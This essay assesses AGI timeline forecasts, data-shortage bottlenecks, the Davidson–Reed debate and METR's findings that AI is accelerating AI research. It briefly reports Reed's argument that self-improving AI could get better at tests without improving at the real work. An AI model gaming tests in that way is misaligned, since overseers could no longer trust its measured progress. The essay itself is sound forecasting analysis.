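Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported their 60% estimate for algorithms with a list of jobs that AI had failed to do despite decades of effort. Robots struggled to walk, and Waymo had spent 14 years on driving without matching human performance. They concluded that something fundamental was missing. Since 2023, Waymo's cars have become much safer than human drivers, humanoid robots have worked on production lines in trials, and language models have helped prove famous theorems. Whatever was missing, developers have made much progress with larger models and more reinforcement learning. Waymo still hasn't shown that its cars are as cheap as human drivers, which the strict definition also requires.

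The 16% for running costs, the lowest of the ten figures, came from an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times as many as Cotra had assumed. The forecasters argued that imitating a real neuron takes about a thousand artificial ones, and that a neuron computes even when it does not fire. At 2023 prices, a system that matched the brain would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run. Costs would have to fall about 100,000-fold, but the forecasters expected better hardware to reduce them at most a hundredfold.

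Today's prices suggest that a lot of intellectual work takes far less computation than this. $25 buys 625,000 output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, equivalent to about 50 hours of continuous speech. A model that reasons at length can still cost more than a person, as GPT-6 Astra did on the ARC-AGI-3 games. No system does nearly all human work yet, so the forecasters could still be right about what the remaining work requires. But they gave about equal weight to requirements above and below the brain's computation, and the evidence since then favours the lower ones.

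The training requirement also looks easier to meet. Language models can now learn some robot tasks from a handful of attempts, though nobody has solved slow feedback in physical work. Raising the three technical estimates to 90%, 80% and 50% would bring the total to nearly 4%. That is nine times the original figure but still low, and the remaining disagreement would be mainly about robots, factories, regulation and war.

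### How other forecasts have fared

AI forecasts have often been too optimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, going back to 1940, and found that 27 had already proved too early. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2022, the world had a shortage of radiologists. In both cases, impressive early results did not cover the rare and awkward situations that a reliable system has to handle.

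Some recent forecasts have also been too optimistic. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as they predicted, and in July they raised this preliminary figure to 75%. Even so, Kokotajlo had by then brought forward his median date for an AI that a leading developer would value above its entire staff of human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

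Most people have instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public underestimated it most, along with superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that in July. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress.

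Todd also underestimated AI progress, although critics had accused his 2025 article on AGI by 2030 of repeating the industry's hype. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Test scores and revenue are easier to predict than the arrival of AGI, and a forecaster who underestimates them could still be too optimistic about the last, difficult part of the work, which is what delayed self-driving cars. The leaders of AI companies came closest and were only slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18.

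## Whether a shortage of training data would slow progress now

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, but their record is a poor guide if developers are about to run out of the existing human-written text that language models have learned from. If new data are scarce, a developer with plenty of computing power may have no good use for it.

### How long human text will last

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* estimates that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of text good enough to train on, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This 2024 figure allows for training on the same text more than once. Epoch expected developers to exhaust the supply between 2026 and 2032, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* (2024).

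A rough calculation gives similar dates. The number of operations needed to train a language model is about:

6 × parameters × tokens

Developers with more computing power usually enlarge the model and its training text together, so the text they want grows roughly as the square root of training compute. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch's data, training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year between 2010 and 2024, which implies that the text grows by a factor of about 2.1 a year. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens by the end of 2024. At that growth rate, a developer starting from there would reach 300 trillion tokens, Epoch's estimate of the supply, around the end of 2028. A supply of 100 trillion would last until mid-2027 and 1,000 trillion until late 2030, so a tenfold difference in supply changes the date by only about three years.

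Developers already pay for other kinds of data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on computing power. They also use their own computers to produce data, which by some guesses takes around 20% of their compute. At that rate, a company with a $20 billion computing budget would spend $4 billion of it on making data.

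### Using computing power in place of data

The simplest way to get more from a fixed supply of text is to train on it again. Silicon Canals points out that this adds no new human observations. A model trained ten times on a repair manual may memorize it, but it still won't learn about a fault the manual leaves out. In reinforcement learning, a developer can have the model attempt each task more times, but this helps only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

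A model can also write new training examples, known as synthetic data. It might write many solutions to mathematics problems and keep only those that pass a check. How well this works depends mostly on the check. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, of which 50 are right. A perfect checker keeps only those 50. A checker that also accepts 2% of the wrong ones keeps 19 of them, so about 28% of the new data is wrong. If the checker accepts 20% of the wrong ones, as might happen when judging business plans, it keeps 190 of them, and nearly four-fifths of the data is wrong. Spending ten times as much on computing would produce ten times as much data with the same share of errors.

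Smaller companies can also train on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have done this with its models without permission. This method can save a company a lot of computing, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to train on.

### Davidson's plan to learn from less

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson, who updated Cotra's model in 2023, argues that data shortages will slow AI down without stopping it. He expects developers to automate AI research first. The automated researchers would then improve AI software faster and faster on existing chips, a process he calls a software intelligence explosion. Along the way they would find a learning method that needs no more experience than a person does. AI would learn most other jobs only after that, perhaps from a few months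 of recordings.

Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras. In four months, they would collect about 300 years of experience. To learn skills specific to one role, the AI would have to follow the person in that role, as an apprentice would.

The plan works only if a learning method developed on computer tasks also works on everything else. Davidson's main evidence is that methods transfer much better than the networks they train. For example, AlphaZero's procedure trained networks to play both chess and Go. Engineers designed the transformer for text, and it now also handles images and controls robots. Humans evolved their way of learning on the savanna and now use it to learn string theory.

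These examples are good evidence that a method can transfer, but weaker evidence that it will learn quickly when it does. AlphaZero needed 21 million games to learn Go. People are the only known learners that are both general and efficient, and nobody knows how to copy the way they learn. Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency. He is more hopeful about learning that happens while a model works, without changing its weights. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 supports this view, since the model worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most of the players who succeeded.

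Past progress is also hard to extrapolate. Models have needed less and less computation to reach a given level of ability, and forecasters usually credit better algorithms, but Davidson accepts that much of the gain may have come from better data. Developers filtered out bad text and paid experts for good examples. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Improving the data gets harder once they are as good as the best experts can make them, because a model then has to construct better examples than any it has seen. Davidson thinks a model can do this, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

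Davidson also expects AIs to have difficulty learning about new ideas. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI invents a replacement, its successors will have only a few papers to learn from and will have to generate the tutorials themselves. Davidson would still be surprised if such difficulties more than doubled the length of the software explosion. He is less confident about the stage before the explosion. If skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to other tasks, developers may have to build training data for most parts of AI research, which could cause a significant delay.

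### Reed's objection that the data do not exist

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that more efficient learning can't make up for missing data, because even a thousandfold improvement in efficiency doesn't help a learner with nothing to learn from. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at tests without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to represent.

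Reed thinks code is unusual because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions of the work and advice about it. A model trained on these is like an AlphaZero trained on chess commentary instead of chess. Reed gives the example of the board game Dominion, which Claude could write about persuasively but wasn't very good at playing.

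Reed doesn't think simulation solves this, partly because an AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation is realistic. He notes that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. He also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that some information comes into existence only when people make choices. A company can't look up how many people will buy a new kind of phone, because many buyers won't know they want one until they see it in a shop. An AI could simulate a million customers, but it would be learning from its own guesses about them.

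Reed told Transformer that a lack of data would also slow the automation of AI research itself. That work includes designing experiments, coordinating teams, running large computer clusters and manufacturing chips, and much of the knowledge it requires is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt would fail. Together, such delays could add several years.

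This is right only if general skills are a poor substitute for practice at the particular job. SPADE's results fit that view, since its model improved most on tasks like those it had practised. Waymo's experience does too, because its cars had to drive in real traffic to reveal failures that engineers had not thought to simulate. However, Reed was writing in May 2026, when the best models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can learn unfamiliar games by playing them. By November they had nearly solved it, and a model that can learn a game this way does not need records of other people playing it. Claude Fable 5.2 had also improved by then at controlling robots on tasks it had never explicitly trained on.

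Reed's point about markets is harder to answer with test scores, but it applies to people too. A newly hired manager doesn't know what next year's customers will want, and learns partly from their response. An AI with the same general ability could start work and learn the same way. Reed shows that it would not begin with superhuman business judgement, but AGI in the sense of human-level intellectual work doesn't require that.

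Davidson and Reed also disagree about how easily developers will get access to real work. AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on customer data. Davidson thinks the companies could pay customers enough to change their minds, or train a separate model for each customer's exclusive use. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the software explosion. Reed expects owners of valuable data to become much more powerful, and advises them to use that power.

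### Must experts demonstrate every skill?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted in Transformer, suspects that a model can become competent at a skill only by training on "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" for it. A trajectory is a step-by-step record of someone doing a task. For an accountant preparing a spreadsheet, it would show which figures they checked and what they did when two didn't match, as well as the finished spreadsheet.

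How serious this would be depends on how many people can provide the recordings. Suppose a person takes three years to learn a job, and a model needs a thousand times as much experience, the gap Cotra assumed. The model would then need 3,000 years of recordings. If the job is common, 9,000 people could record that much in four months. If only 50 people in the world do it, they would need 60 years. Privacy can make even a common job hard to record. Therapists see millions of patients, but very few sessions are available to train on.

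Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for several leading developers, says a lack of experts already holds this work back. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. Filming experts at work produces material too unstructured for current training methods. McIntyre has a commercial interest in the value of expert labour, but his account fits the prices developers pay for good tasks.

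Models have often learned a skill without demonstrations of it, which is evidence against Patel's view. R1-Zero improved its reasoning without imitating human solutions during reinforcement learning, and AlphaProof found most of the proofs it trained on. But in both cases, a program could check the results. Patel's view is therefore more plausible for work such as therapy, where demonstrations may be a developer's best guide to quality.

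### Can scale make up for slow learning?

A more sweeping objection is that a system that learns skills slowly isn't generally intelligent, however many it has. On this view, general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience, because the world keeps changing. More data and computing power would add more "frozen" skills without giving the system this ability. One sceptic who made this argument in late 2025 put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than one in 1,000.

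The sceptic's main example is AlphaStar. Even a professional who had played StarCraft II for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only about 23 years of practice. The sceptic compared this with 60,000 years for AlphaStar and concluded that people learn over 2,500 times faster. The ratio is about 1,000 using the better estimate of 23,000 years for the whole league, and about 80 using the 1,900 years that each agent played. But hardly anyone practises for 23 full years, and a single agent still learned nearly a thousand times more slowly than a professional with two full years of practice. AlphaStar also stopped learning once training ended, so opponents who met it repeatedly could in principle find its weaknesses and keep exploiting them.

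AlphaStar is a poor guide to what a language model can do after training, though. The argument depends on the assumption that a system with fixed weights can't adapt, but language models learned the ARC-AGI-3 games and some of the humanoid tasks after very little practice. They needed enormous amounts of training before they could learn so quickly, but a developer has to do that training only once and can then use the model on many tasks.

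Some of the sceptic's other evidence is out of date. In 2025, the sceptic could ask why no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field, but Claude has since produced one, a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. The sceptic's argument also relies on Ord's pessimistic estimates of the returns to reinforcement learning, which can't by themselves rule out progress from better algorithms or base models.

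*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* makes the more moderate case that language models may be much stronger in crystallised intelligence (the use of stored knowledge and skills) than in fluid intelligence (the ability to handle something new), with no sharp boundary between the two. This would explain how a model can do very well on a university entrance exam and still be mediocre at many jobs. It also leaves room for fluid intelligence to improve, as it seems to have done in 2026. It is still unclear whether a model can keep learning over months in a job, as people do, and a few hours spent on a game is not much evidence that it can.

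### Faster progress where answers are clear

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The finding is evidence against a shortage of training data already holding AI back, since such a shortage should slow progress.

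Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

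METR's finding counts against the idea that running low on human text must slow AI down soon. It is weaker evidence about the kind of data Reed thinks is missing, because developers can most easily produce their own data for well-specified tasks. Outsiders also can't check how METR assessed possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

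Models did less well in METR's tests on tasks that require judgement. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software problems that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on an open-ended research task, the model chose poorly when deciding which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. A later version, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

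*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, reports a wider set of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement that researchers acquire through experience and rarely write down, so the results favour Reed's view. But the gap may not last, since models also did badly on ARC-AGI-3 until a few months before they mastered it.

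Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress without faster growth in computing power would take about ten times as much research labour. She assumes that growing computing power and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, so algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. She also assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so tripling the rate of improvement takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. She raises this to roughly ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up.

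This simple model does not include data as a separate input. With the inputs Cotra uses, ten times as much labour makes algorithms improve about 3.2 (10^(1/2)) times as fast. If data were a third, equally important input and its supply stayed the same, they would improve about 2.2 (10^(1/3)) times as fast. A data shortage of this kind would reduce the effect of automated research but not eliminate it. The shortage would slow progress more if some skills could not improve at all without new data.

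### What a data limit would do to the forecasts

Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 is for what the AI Futures Project calls Automated Coder, the point at which a leading developer would rather give up its human programmers than its AI. His co-forecaster Eli Lifland moved his own median from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again, before METR published its findings on Anthropic. Todd has since extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might nearly automate it by the end of that year.

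A shortage of real-world data should delay automated programming less than AGI, since code is plentiful and easy to check. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* disputes this, arguing that automated programmers would have to reason reliably through months-long projects, of which few suitable records exist. But models now complete software tasks much longer than most of those they were trained on, so they may not need records of whole projects.

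The delay could be larger for AGI. If, for illustration, AGI would follow Automated Coder by one year with plentiful data, Davidson's upper limit would extend that to two years. Reed's objection might mean five rounds of collecting data and retraining, which at nine months each would add nearly four years.

| Forecaster | Automated Coder | AGI with plentiful data | AGI if the wait doubles | AGI after five extra rounds |
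|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | mid-2029 | mid-2030 | spring 2033 |
| Lifland | mid-2030 | mid-2031 | mid-2032 | spring 2035 |

The AGI dates follow from these assumptions and are not the forecasters' own. The dates also depend on developers waiting for automated programming before they start collecting the data. Developers already spend billions of dollars a year on such data, and each round they finish before then would shorten the delay by nine months.

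The sceptic who gives AGI less than a one in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032 already assumes that slow learning and missing data will hold AI back, so a data limit is no reason to make that forecast later. Without the limit, AGI could arrive much sooner than the sceptic expects. If automated researchers found a method as efficient as human learning in 2030, and recording people at work took another year, AGI could arrive before the end of 2032. To put the odds below one in 1,000, someone would have to be almost certain both that no such method will appear in time and that today's methods cannot produce AGI without one.
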